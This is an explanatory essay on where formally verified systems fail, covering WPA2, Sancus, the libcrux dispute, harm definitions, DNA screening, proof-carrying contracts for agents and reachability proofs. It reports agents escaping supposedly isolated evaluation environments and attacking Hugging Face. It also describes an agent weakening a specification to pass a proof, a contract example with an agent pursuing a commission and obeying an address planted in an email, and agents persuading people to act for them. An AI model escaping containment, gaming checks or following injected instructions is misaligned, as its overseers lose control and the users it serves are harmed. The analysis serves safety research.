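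In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing a password or learning the key. Their attack used the nonce, a number that the sender combines with the key and must never use twice with the same key. It works as follows:

1. The router sends the third message. The laptop installs the key, sets the nonce to 0 and sends a confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation.
3. The router assumes its message got lost and sends it again.
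4. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the nonce to 0, so it encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

An attacker can decrypt traffic and replay old messages when nonces repeat. The attacker can also forge messages in both directions under one of WPA2's three encryption schemes.

The attack on WPA2 did not disprove either earlier result. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that the encryption is secure, but not that the two are secure together. This kind of encryption is secure only if nonces never repeat, which the handshake proof did not establish. The encryption proof had a model gap, because it falsely assumed that the rest of WPA2 would never repeat a nonce. The handshake proof arguably had a specification gap too, since people want more from a handshake than a secret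 key.

The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed them by combining handshake messages with a power-saving feature seemingly unrelated to security. They concluded that a formal model of the standard would help. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built one that included the handshakes, the encryption and the power-saving feature, and let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. Their model exhibited the known attacks when it left out the latest repairs, and an automated prover established that the keys stay secret when the repairs are included.

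Cremers and colleagues describe the 2005 proofs as "proof sketches", so the WPA2 case is not a failure of machine-checked verification. Their own work shows that a better model can expose this kind of attack, although they knew which attacks it had to include. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and few people would have identified the power-saving feature as relevant.

The second security case is Sancus, a research processor for small networked devices. It provides enclaves, memory regions that the device's other software cannot read or alter. An attacker can still learn about an enclave by interrupting it and measuring how long the processor takes to respond. The designers of a version protected against this attack proved on paper that attackers learn nothing by interrupting an enclave that they could not learn without interrupts.

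*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) examined Sancus and VRASED, two designs with proofs. It reports more than 16 places where a model differed from the real system or left something out, and attacks that violated properties the designers had proved. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues) later traced the Sancus problems to the code that defines the circuit, while the formal model seemed sound. An automated tool then found two more bugs in that code. Engineers can repair a circuit to fit its model, as chip makers do, but only after someone notices that the two differ.

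### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, which has verified many of its core modules. In November 2025, a fault came to light that made the library produce wrong results on certain platforms. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reported further vulnerabilities in February and accused the field of promising too much.

A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that verified libraries still contain bugs, usually in unverified connecting code, but that nobody had found one in libcrux's verified code. According to the post, an older library, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting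 code.

The reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, named three faults. Two were in Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM turns a d-bit number x into

> 3329x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number

A program rounds a division in this way by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Here it should add half of 2ᵈ, but the specification added 1,664, the right constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. When d is 1 and x is 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The error is real, but Symbolic Software overstates it by saying that the specification disagrees with the official standard on every input at five settings of d. Both give 0 for an input of 0 when d is 11. The second fault was a missing conversion between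 two ways of representing a polynomial.

Neither fault in the specification affected users, because the program followed the standard. This meant the program didn't match the specification, so nobody could have proved that it did, and trying to would have exposed the mistakes. But Cryspen had told its tools to admit the relevant proofs, which means accepting them without checking.

The third fault was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Cryspen's default settings skipped checking slow modules, including the one containing this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the check on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

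Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reruns its proofs automatically whenever the code changes. That statement is compatible with the critic's findings if the automatic run skips the slow modules, but then "verified" means less than a user would expect. Bhargavan wrote before the findings about specifications appeared, and had already said that parts of libcrux remained unverified. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

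Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later put the findings in a paper, *Verification Theatre* (2026), which counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at 16 across six projects. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

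So the critic's own count mostly supports Bhargavan's claim that most bugs occur in unverified code. It also shows that specifications can stay wrong for a long time if nobody runs the proofs that depend on them.

### What the cases have in common

In all of these cases, the faults were in what the machine-checked proofs assumed or did not cover, not in the proofs' reasoning. This is partly a matter of logic, because a sound proof leaves no other place for faults. But it was not obvious in advance that the checking tools would so rarely be at fault, or that so many faults would be in such small parts of the systems. The interfaces that caused trouble in the distributed systems were only a few hundred lines each. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed only at the trusted parts, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they reported.

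Specification errors were rarer than errors in unverified code, but they occurred in IronFleet, HACL*, libcrux and Amazon's aws-c-common library. They are also harder to notice, because they may not cause a crash. IronFleet's server worked correctly, and its incomplete specification would have mattered only if a programmer had broken the protection against repeated requests.

These cases cannot show how often verified systems fail. WPA2 and Sancus are well known because somebody broke them, and a verified system that nobody has attacked would not appear in such a list. Fonseca and colleagues studied mainly source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. The cases also lack a common denominator, such as hours of use or the number of verified systems in service. Fonseca and colleagues declined to compare their total with the 555 bugs in unverified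 systems, which were much larger and had far more users. Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that a fair test would determine which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, but none of these studies did so.

Nearly all the cases also concern software, for which world models are easiest to write. Networks, programming languages and processors have manuals that describe their behaviour, and engineers can reproduce a failure and correct the model. No manual describes how pedestrians behave, so a larger share of the faults in an AI system that works among people will probably be in its world model. Premises about AI systems can be wrong even inside computers. Krentsel and colleagues cite the breaches of July 2026, in which agents left evaluation environments that their developers had wrongly assumed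 to be isolated. Most of the specifications above came from people who wanted them to be right, but an AI agent may weaken a specification to get its proof accepted.

| Case | What the proof covered | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (2017) | Servers keep copies of data consistent | 16 bugs, including crashes, lost data and false verification reports | Unverified code and its assumptions (11), checking tools (3), specifications (2) |
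| CompCert (2022 review) | Compiled code behaves like its source | Wrong instructions in rare cases | Mostly unverified code; some errors in the processor model |
| WPA2 (proofs 2005, attack 2017) | The handshake keeps the key secret | Reinstalling a key made nonces repeat | World model: the encryption proof assumed fresh nonces. Arguably also the handshake's specification |
| Sancus and VRASED (2022) | Isolation of protected software, including during interrupts on Sancus | Attacks violated proved properties | World model: it differed from the real system or left things out |
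| lean-zip (2026) | Decompression reverses compression | A crash on a false file size; a memory overflow | Missing specification for the parser; unverified Lean runtime |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | Many core modules match their specifications, though the tools skipped some proofs | 13 vulnerabilities by the critic's count | Unverified code (9), specifications and proofs (4) |

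## Choosing properties that need less of the world to be modelled

A false premise can undermine a guarantee only if the proof uses it. Engineers can therefore shrink the trusted base before they prove anything by choosing a property that depends on fewer facts about the world. But a weaker property may leave out some of what people wanted, so a smaller world model often brings a larger specification gap.

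### A ladder of properties

These four promises are increasingly ambitious: "the program never writes outside its buffer", "the agent never spends more than its budget", "the robot never touches a person" and "the system never causes harm".

A buffer is a block of memory that a program reserves for its data. To prove that a program never writes outside its buffer, a verifier needs the rules of the programming language and a model of the processor and its memory. Manuals describe these, but the model can still be wrong. For instance, rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, so a program that writes only inside its buffer may still corrupt data outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

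The budget promise also depends on assumptions about institutions. The agent's records must account for everything the bank will charge, including fees and pending payments, and the agent must have no other way to spend the money. Someone can check most of this against contracts and bank statements.

The third promise requires a model of floors, brakes, sensors and pedestrians. Engineers can allow for uncertainty about the brakes by modelling a wider range of behaviour than the real brakes show, but they still have to decide how much wider. They also have to define a person in terms a machine can apply. The promise never to cause harm requires all this, plus an account of everything that might follow from the system's actions and a judgement about which consequences are bad.

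These premises accumulate. The robot's controller is itself a program, and if it writes outside its buffer it may overwrite the speed limit.

A property with fewer premises can be harder to write down. Nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a car's vision software to classify every object correctly, but engineers can state that the car must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend looking for specifications of whole systems when the parts are hard to define, although a property such as collision avoidance requires modelling much more of the world than one about the software's outputs.

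### Grading world models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and safety specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked, not how likely it is to work. The tables below add what people would still have to trust at each level. A causal model, in the first table, describes how changing one thing affects others. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that provably allows every behaviour of a more detailed one, and possibly others.

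| Level | World model | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the program contain unstated assumptions | Conditions in use resemble those in training |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its predictions in unfamiliar situations |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test against established scientific models | Its results where science offers nothing to compare them with |
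| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts audit in full | The experts and the science they rely on |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws within their range, and facts about the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification is enough, and the hardware runs the program correctly |

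| Level | Safety specification | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The system's behaviour as a whole |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | The judges, and the choice of cases they see |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | The AI system's reading of the text |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | The limited properties are enough |
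| 4 | Logical formulas that use neural networks to connect concepts such as "person" to physical things | The networks' recognition of those things |
| 5 | Formal specifications that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | The auditors, and the way the parts combine |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | The authors left nothing important out |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want in any setting | The account is complete, and reflects the right people's wishes |

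The highest levels of the two lists cannot be combined, because a specification for every possible world can cover little beyond inputs and outputs, while a complete account of what people want covers nearly everything that happens to them. Choosing a less demanding specification usually means accepting level 3 in the second table to make a better world model feasible. The robot's rule about *detected* persons is at level 3. If a neural network decided what counted as a person, the rule would be at level 4, and the network would become part of the trusted base.

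### Why harm is hard to define

To prove that a system never causes harm, engineers need a formal definition of harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed one based on causal models, and Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, sketch a version of it.

In a causal model of this kind, equations give the value of each variable from the values of its causes. To find what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable to a different value and recalculates everything that depends on it. In simplified form, X = x rather than X = x′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if setting X to x′ would have produced o′. The definition of harm also requires a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, which expresses how good it is, and a default utility, which expresses what is normal in the situation.

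> X = x causes harm if the actual outcome o has a utility below the default, and some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome o′ with a higher utility than o.

The choice of default can change whether an action counts as harm. Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital and brings a patient's painkillers an hour late because it took a slow route, when a faster one would have got them there on time. The patient's utility is 1 if the painkillers arrive on time, 0.6 if they are an hour late and 0.3 if they never arrive. The faster route would have been better for the patient, so the second condition holds. If the default is the punctual service that human porters used to provide, the robot caused harm, because 0.6 is below 1. If the default is no delivery service, it did not, because 0.6 is above 0.3.

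The default is part of the model in this definition, so the verifier takes it as given. A proof that the robot never harms patients would therefore depend on a number expressing what patients are entitled to expect, and nobody can determine that number from measurements taken in the hospital.

The simple test for causation also gives strange results. If two robots block the same fire exit, moving only one would leave it blocked, so under the test neither robot's position caused the blockage. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated and regard their account of harm as a starting point.

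Applying a formal definition of harm would be harder still. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on their health, their finances and what they do next, so a verifier would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This would require modelling less of the world, but it would also require a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a formal definition has to settle them all.

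### Forbidding more than harm

Engineers can avoid defining harm by using a proxy, which is something that usually accompanies harm but is easier to define and measure. Collisions recorded by a bumper sensor would be a natural proxy for injuries caused by the robot. But a robot trained to minimise recorded collisions might learn to hit people with parts that have no sensor. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable when a capable AI system optimises against it.

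A *conservative* proxy is meant to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. It forbids everything harmful and, as a price, some things that are harmless. The delivery robot offers a simple example. At 2 m/s it covers 0.4 m during its reaction time, which leaves 1.1 m of the 1.5 m detection distance for braking, so it needs a deceleration of at least 2²/(2 × 1.1), or about 1.8 m/s². Suppose the engineers limit it to 0.5 m/s:

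> required deceleration = 0.5²/(2 × 1.4) ≈ 0.09 m/s²

The proof now needs only a twentieth of the deceleration. The wet floor, which allowed 1 m/s², is no longer a model gap, and nobody has to measure the friction very carefully. But every journey takes four times as long, including the many with a dry floor and an empty corridor. The robot can still hit someone its sensor misses.

More ambitious proposals would require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world, or even to find out about it. This would rule out many harms without anyone having to list them. Applied strictly, it would also rule out most uses of the system, since even answering a question influences the person who asked it.

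Someone must also judge whether a conservative proxy is sufficient. A speed limit that suits a corridor with standing adults might not suit one with crawling infants.

### Safety proofs for synthetic DNA

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They propose barriers at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only after secure hardware had checked a proof of safety. Nobody would then need to trust the customer or the AI system that had designed the sequence.

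In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this asks for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and proving a new molecule safe would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is similarly sceptical about proofs that DNA machines or drones will behave well in the real world. The thousand years are presumably figurative, and AI may speed biology up considerably. But better proof search would not be enough, because the proofs need facts about cells that nobody has discovered yet. A central gap, according to *Is that DNA dangerous*, is that scientists cannot yet predict what a single DNA sequence will do in an unknown organism.

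If no adequate model of biology exists, a machine that requires a proof of safety will make nothing. In this respect the proposal is an extremely conservative proxy, and the objection shows that it would be useless rather than dangerous. It would become dangerous later if laboratories that needed DNA persuaded a regulator to accept a poor model of biology, because machines would then accept valid proofs based on false premises.

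Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the much narrower goal of building synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The simplest specification would be that the machine never makes a sequence matching an entry on a given list. A verifier could establish this with a model of the machine and a method for comparing strings of letters, and biology would be needed only to compile the list.

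According to *Is that DNA dangerous*, broad screening against such a list can flag harmless sequences, such as those for mitochondrial proteins, and still miss toxins from organisms nobody has studied. Companies that receive too many alerts cannot examine each one properly. Some regulated toxins also have beneficial uses. When the screening project SecureDNA considered how large its database would have to be, it acknowledged that the number of harmful agents is unknown by definition. As a rough guide, it used known viruses, whose sequences in one reference database totalled about 4.3 billion base pairs in May 2019.

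SecureDNA also planned to include decoys, plausible sequences that pose no threat, so that anyone who found an entry would learn little about which agents are dangerous. This design deliberately blocks some harmless orders and burdens legitimate researchers, who would have to apply for an exemption if they worked on a blocked virus.

Providers can also use information unrelated to what a sequence does. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* recommends screening the customer as well as the sequence, so that providers can stop dangerous orders and report suspicious buyers. This helps with sequences that no list contains, but it adds premises about identity documents and people's intentions. A guarantee about one machine would also not cover a customer who ordered harmless-looking fragments from several providers and joined them together.

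The narrow version is therefore feasible and worth having, but it can guarantee only that a machine will not make anything on the list. The original proposal was to guarantee that nothing the machine makes will hurt people.

### Contracts for AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies the narrow approach to AI agents that shop, book and pay. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

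The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can act only through the tools the Airlock provides. Each tool has a model listing every state that may arise while the tool runs, including changes that come from outside. Before the Airlock runs a tool, the agent must supply a proof of the following statement:

> For every state s that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see, and every state s′ that the tool's model allows from s, the contract's clauses hold in s′.

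The Airlock writes this statement itself and checks the proof. It also requires a proof that the model allows at least one state, since otherwise the agent could satisfy the condition trivially with a call the model does not cover. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking costing at most €1,000 respects the budget, because the total cannot exceed €1,900. No valid proof exists for a booking that might cost €1,200.

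In the example, the agent also tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and to send the passport to an address planted in an email. The Airlock refuses both requests because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so it does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

The central theorem establishes *compliance*, meaning that the clauses hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent tries. But the clauses concern the Airlock's records, while *safety* concerns the money that leaves the family's account and the people who see the passport. To infer safety from compliance, the framework needs its assumptions of fidelity (the records are correct) and adequacy (acceptable records imply safety).

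The parties can make fidelity easier to achieve by choosing records that claim less. An entry that means "the hotel confirmed the booking at three o'clock" stays true even if the hotel cancels at four. If the entry means "the hotel is holding a room", a cancellation makes it false, so the proof needs a premise about the hotel's conduct. The proof for the first entry requires modelling less of the world, but the family wants a room, and a past confirmation doesn't establish that the hotel is still holding one.

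The hotel ratings involve a similar trade-off. The parties choose an AI model and a prompt in advance, and agree to treat the model's rating as the truth. The rule can then refer to the recorded rating without assuming anything about whether the beds are comfortable. However, a hotel owner might write a description that gets a higher rating from the model than the hotel would get from a guest. In both cases, the parties must assume less about their records but more about the contract.

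The framework removes any assumption about the agent's intentions, so the parties can replace the agent with a more capable or less honest one and keep the same argument. The argument still assumes that the agent is isolated, because an agent with another route to the internet could send money or documents without going through the Airlock. The escapes of July 2026 are a reason to examine that assumption closely. Even an isolated agent may leak information if it runs on an outside company's AI model, since the company receives whatever the agent sends for processing.

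The paper proposes that the parties record who is responsible for each remaining premise, what evidence supports it and which risks they have accepted. A contract can still be badly written. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could comply fully and still arrange a useless trip. A contract might also suit both parties but harm somebody else.

The theorems have machine-checked proofs in Lean, but the paper leaves practical evaluation to later work, so it doesn't show whether people can write good contracts or whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough. It recommends that any evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every request would commit no violations.

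### From power grids to firewalls

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, has to make these choices within a budget and a deadline. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, published the first plan for the programme in February 2024. A revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits.

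The plan was to use frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models of the relevant part of the world, to search for proofs, and to train controllers that were easy to verify. Because the guarantees would depend on the models, teams of people would audit them. The programme would then demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or optimising clinical trials. One stated purpose was to challenge the claim that nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. Dalrymple hoped that success would help produce a scientific consensus and make it rational for countries to cooperate on using powerful AI only with such guarantees.

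In November 2025, ARIA stopped its search for a team to develop the machine-learning skills the method needed and decided to broaden its tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so those skills would probably arrive anyway and there was less reason to pay a dedicated team. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure, which had moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

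Dalrymple gave two reasons for the new applications. If AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and people get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical industries. The tools should also help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

In May 2026 *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the plan by Ammann, the programme's current director, confirmed that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools. It added a political reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity came first because AI was getting better at attacks and an earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.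 Proving much larger systems correct had been too laborious, but AI might change that.

These reasons do not include the physical world proving too difficult to model, so the change is not evidence that the original aim was impossible. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the plans include tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to test the original claim about specifying safety in the real world.

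Harm also remains part of the programme's theory. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. In the hospital, the baseline would be no deliveries at all, so the late painkillers would not count as harm.

### The risks that narrow properties leave out

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that systems more capable than humans will pursue unintended goals and that people will lose control of them. An agent can stay within its buffer and its budget while deceiving the people it works for. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Machine learning will remain better than explicit programs at some tasks, so people will keep using it and will still have to deal with the risks.

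Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and recommend starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They consider this specification quite easy to write, although a system that met it would still let in a thief with a stolen password. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that verified security, location limits on AI hardware and remote shutdown switches would be useful even if the more ambitious proposals failed.

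Proving a narrow property can help prevent a large disaster, because large disasters often depend on small failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got out of their test environment through software vulnerabilities. A narrow proof about that software would have kept them in if its premises had held, and it would not have needed a definition of harm or a theory of the agents' goals.

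Narrow guarantees together provide a broad one only if every way a disaster could happen involves something they protect. That is a claim about the whole world, which narrow properties were supposed to avoid. Tegmark and Omohundro try to meet this condition by placing barriers at many stages, from chip factories to drones, so that an attacker who gets past one will face another. Persuasion is harder to block in this way. An agent that cannot spend money or leave its computer may still be able to send messages, and someone who believes them can spend money for it or move it to another computer.

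## Over-approximating the dynamics in reachability proofs

The proof of even a narrow guarantee about a moving machine needs some premise about the physical world, but that premise doesn't have to be an exact figure. For example, engineers can assume only that a delivery robot's deceleration stays within a certain range. The resulting model is an **over-approximation**, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models of this kind wherever they are feasible.

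### From one prediction to a set

An ordinary simulation starts from one state and predicts one future. Engineers write it as a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state (for the robot, its position and speed), u is the controller's command and f gives the rate at which the state changes. To allow for everything that f leaves out, they add a set W:

> dx/dt ∈ f(x, u) + W

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". The real rate of change may differ from f(x, u) by any amount in W, and that amount can change from moment to moment. W is the **disturbance bound**, the assumed limit on everything the equations omit. The disturbance is nondeterministic, so a proof must cover every way it could vary.

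The proof then has three steps:

1. Describe the states in which the system may start and the states that count as unsafe.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system could get into at each time, from any of those starts and under any disturbance in W. This is the **reachable set**.
3. Check that the reachable set and the unsafe set never have a state in common.

Software can compute the exact reachable set only in special cases, so it usually computes a larger set that contains the exact one. If the check in step 3 passes for the larger set, it would also pass for the exact set, though the extra states can make it fail unnecessarily.

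A short lemma carries the result over from the model to the world:

> If every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the model, and no behaviour of the model is unsafe, then no behaviour of the real system is unsafe.

The lemma cannot show that the real system is unsafe, because an overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe set may come from behaviours that only the model has. The lemma's first condition is also a claim about the world that none of the three steps establishes.

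### Propagating sets

The simplest way to represent a set of states is to give each variable a lower and an upper limit. With two variables, these limits form a rectangle, and the software computes a new rectangle for each time step. Rectangles don't record how the variables depend on each other. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the centre, roughly as a pendulum's position and speed go round in a cycle. The smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the software's square is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set has not grown.

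A zonotope avoids this. It consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁ to gₚ, and it contains every point

> c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with each β between −1 and 1

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a symmetrical polygon. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) uses zonotopes for linear systems. At each time step, the software multiplies the zonotope's centre and arrows by a matrix and appends the arrows of W to the list. Turning a zonotope only turns its arrows, so the pendulum's set keeps its size. The list gets longer with every step, so the software eventually has to replace many arrows with a few that cover at least as much.

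Any approximation used in a reachability proof must produce a set that contains every state the system can reach. Liu and colleagues prove that treating the disturbance as constant within each sampling interval may give too small a set, because a real disturbance can change during the interval. They use this approximation when fitting models to data but not when proving that a controller is safe.

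Some of the growth in a reachable set comes from real uncertainty. If each step multiplies an existing deviation by r and adds a new one of up to δ, then with r = 1.1 the deviation can reach about 1,160δ after 50 steps. With r = 0.9 it never exceeds 10δ. A controller that corrects deviations can bring r below 1, which is why proofs about controlled machines can cover long periods.

Nonlinear systems are harder. The software replaces f near the current state with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the error. The bound grows with the size of the reachable set, so a large set makes the next one even larger. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) reports this problem with a model of an industrial robot arm. The model's friction term changes steeply near zero speed, and some of the error bounds diverged in runs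 of only five steps.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set. It treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game and computes, for each state x, a value V(x) that measures how close the system comes to the unsafe set if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. Where V(x) is positive, some controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance in W. The method handles nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape, and it yields the controller. But V is the solution of a partial differential equation, which software usually solves on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points. An arm with six joints has twelve variables and would need 10²⁴ points.

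### The delivery robot with ranges

Suppose the engineers no longer trust the robot's reaction time of 0.2 s or its deceleration of 2 m/s². They allow any reaction time up to 0.3 s and any deceleration of at least 1 m/s². The longest stop combines the slowest reaction with the weakest braking, so they need to check only that case:

> stopping distance from 2 m/s = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 m

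The robot detects people from only 1.5 m, so the proof fails at this speed. To restore it, the engineers must limit the speed v so that 0.3v + v²/2 is at most 1.5 m, which gives a maximum of about 1.46 m/s. With the exact figures the limit was about 2.08 m/s, so the wider ranges reduce the permitted speed by 30 per cent. The model now covers the wet floor, where the robot could brake at only 1 m/s².

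Spilt cooking oil might reduce the robot's deceleration below the assumed minimum of 1 m/s². If the oil allowed only 0.5 m/s², the robot would need more than 2.5 m to stop from 1.46 m/s. The engineers now have to believe only that the deceleration never falls below 1 m/s², rather than that it equals 2 m/s². This is a weaker claim, but it still has to hold on every floor the robot will cross.

### Where the bounds come from

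Some bounds come from physics. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can accelerate or brake, and therefore how quickly another vehicle can get in the way. But the proof for the delivery robot needs a minimum braking strength, and physics doesn't provide a useful one because a floor can have almost no friction.

Other bounds come from industrial standards. For example, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no part of a person's body approaches a robot faster than 1.6 m/s. Someone who runs or falls can exceed that speed.

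For most machines, engineers have to estimate W from measurements. A model is *reachset-conformant* if, at every moment, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), Matthias Althoff and John Dolan introduced the idea in 2012, and Hendrik Roehm and colleagues formalised it in 2016. To build such a model, engineers start with ordinary equations and add disturbances wherever the equations might be wrong. An optimisation program then finds the disturbance set that gives the smallest reachable sets that enclose every recorded measurement. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the method to robots that touch objects, where each contact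 switches the system to different equations.

Checking recorded behaviour against a model in this way is a form of conformance testing. A single measurement outside the reachable set shows that W is too small, but the test cannot prove that W is large enough. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges, engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have, while the lemma requires it for everything the system might do.

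Reachset conformance also covers only where the system can be at each moment, not the order in which it gets there. Proving a requirement such as "the arm stops within a second of the warning" takes *trace conformance*, which means the model can reproduce each complete sequence of measurements. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested reachset-conformant models on a simulated pendulum and found that they enclosed 99 per cent of new runs but could reproduce none of them as complete sequences.

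Statistics can say how much a set of passed tests is worth. Because the fitting procedure looks for the smallest sets that enclose the data, it leaves no margin. Suppose an engineer carries out 99 braking trials with the robot and takes the weakest deceleration as the bound. If the next emergency stop happens under the same conditions, each of the 100 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the next one breaks the bound with a probability of 1 in 100. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove a general version. If W has d adjustable sizes and engineers fit them to n test runs, the expected probability that the model covers a new run is at least

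> 1 − d/(n + 1)

They also derive a bound with a stated confidence level. For the pendulum, which has five adjustable sizes, 500 runs give more than 99.9999 per cent confidence that the model covers at least 95 per cent of new runs. Reducing the expected rate of uncovered runs to one in a million would take five million runs under the simpler formula.

They applied the method to recordings of a KUKA industrial arm, fitting the sets to 200 windows of about half a second and checking them on 100 others. They repeated this with 50 different selections of data. The reachset-conformant models covered about 98 per cent of the new windows, slightly more than the guaranteed average. At that rate, more than a thousand half-second windows in an eight-hour shift would fall outside the model, and a proof that relies on the model would not cover them.

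The guarantee requires the new runs to come from the same distribution as the tests. If all 99 braking trials were on dry floors, the guarantee doesn't cover wet floors.

### Bounds that fail after a change

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested a car's front brake on a bench under eight combinations of temperature and surface condition, including wet and corroded discs. In each test, they recorded pressure and braking torque for 1.5 seconds after applying the brake at 100 km/h. They fitted a model to six of the tests, and the model's reachable sets also enclosed the other two.

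This is modest evidence, because both held-out tests used dry discs and the wet and corroded cases were all in the fitting data. With six adjustable sizes and six tests, the guaranteed expected coverage is only 1 − 6/7, about 14 per cent. The team says useful guarantees would need considerably more tests.

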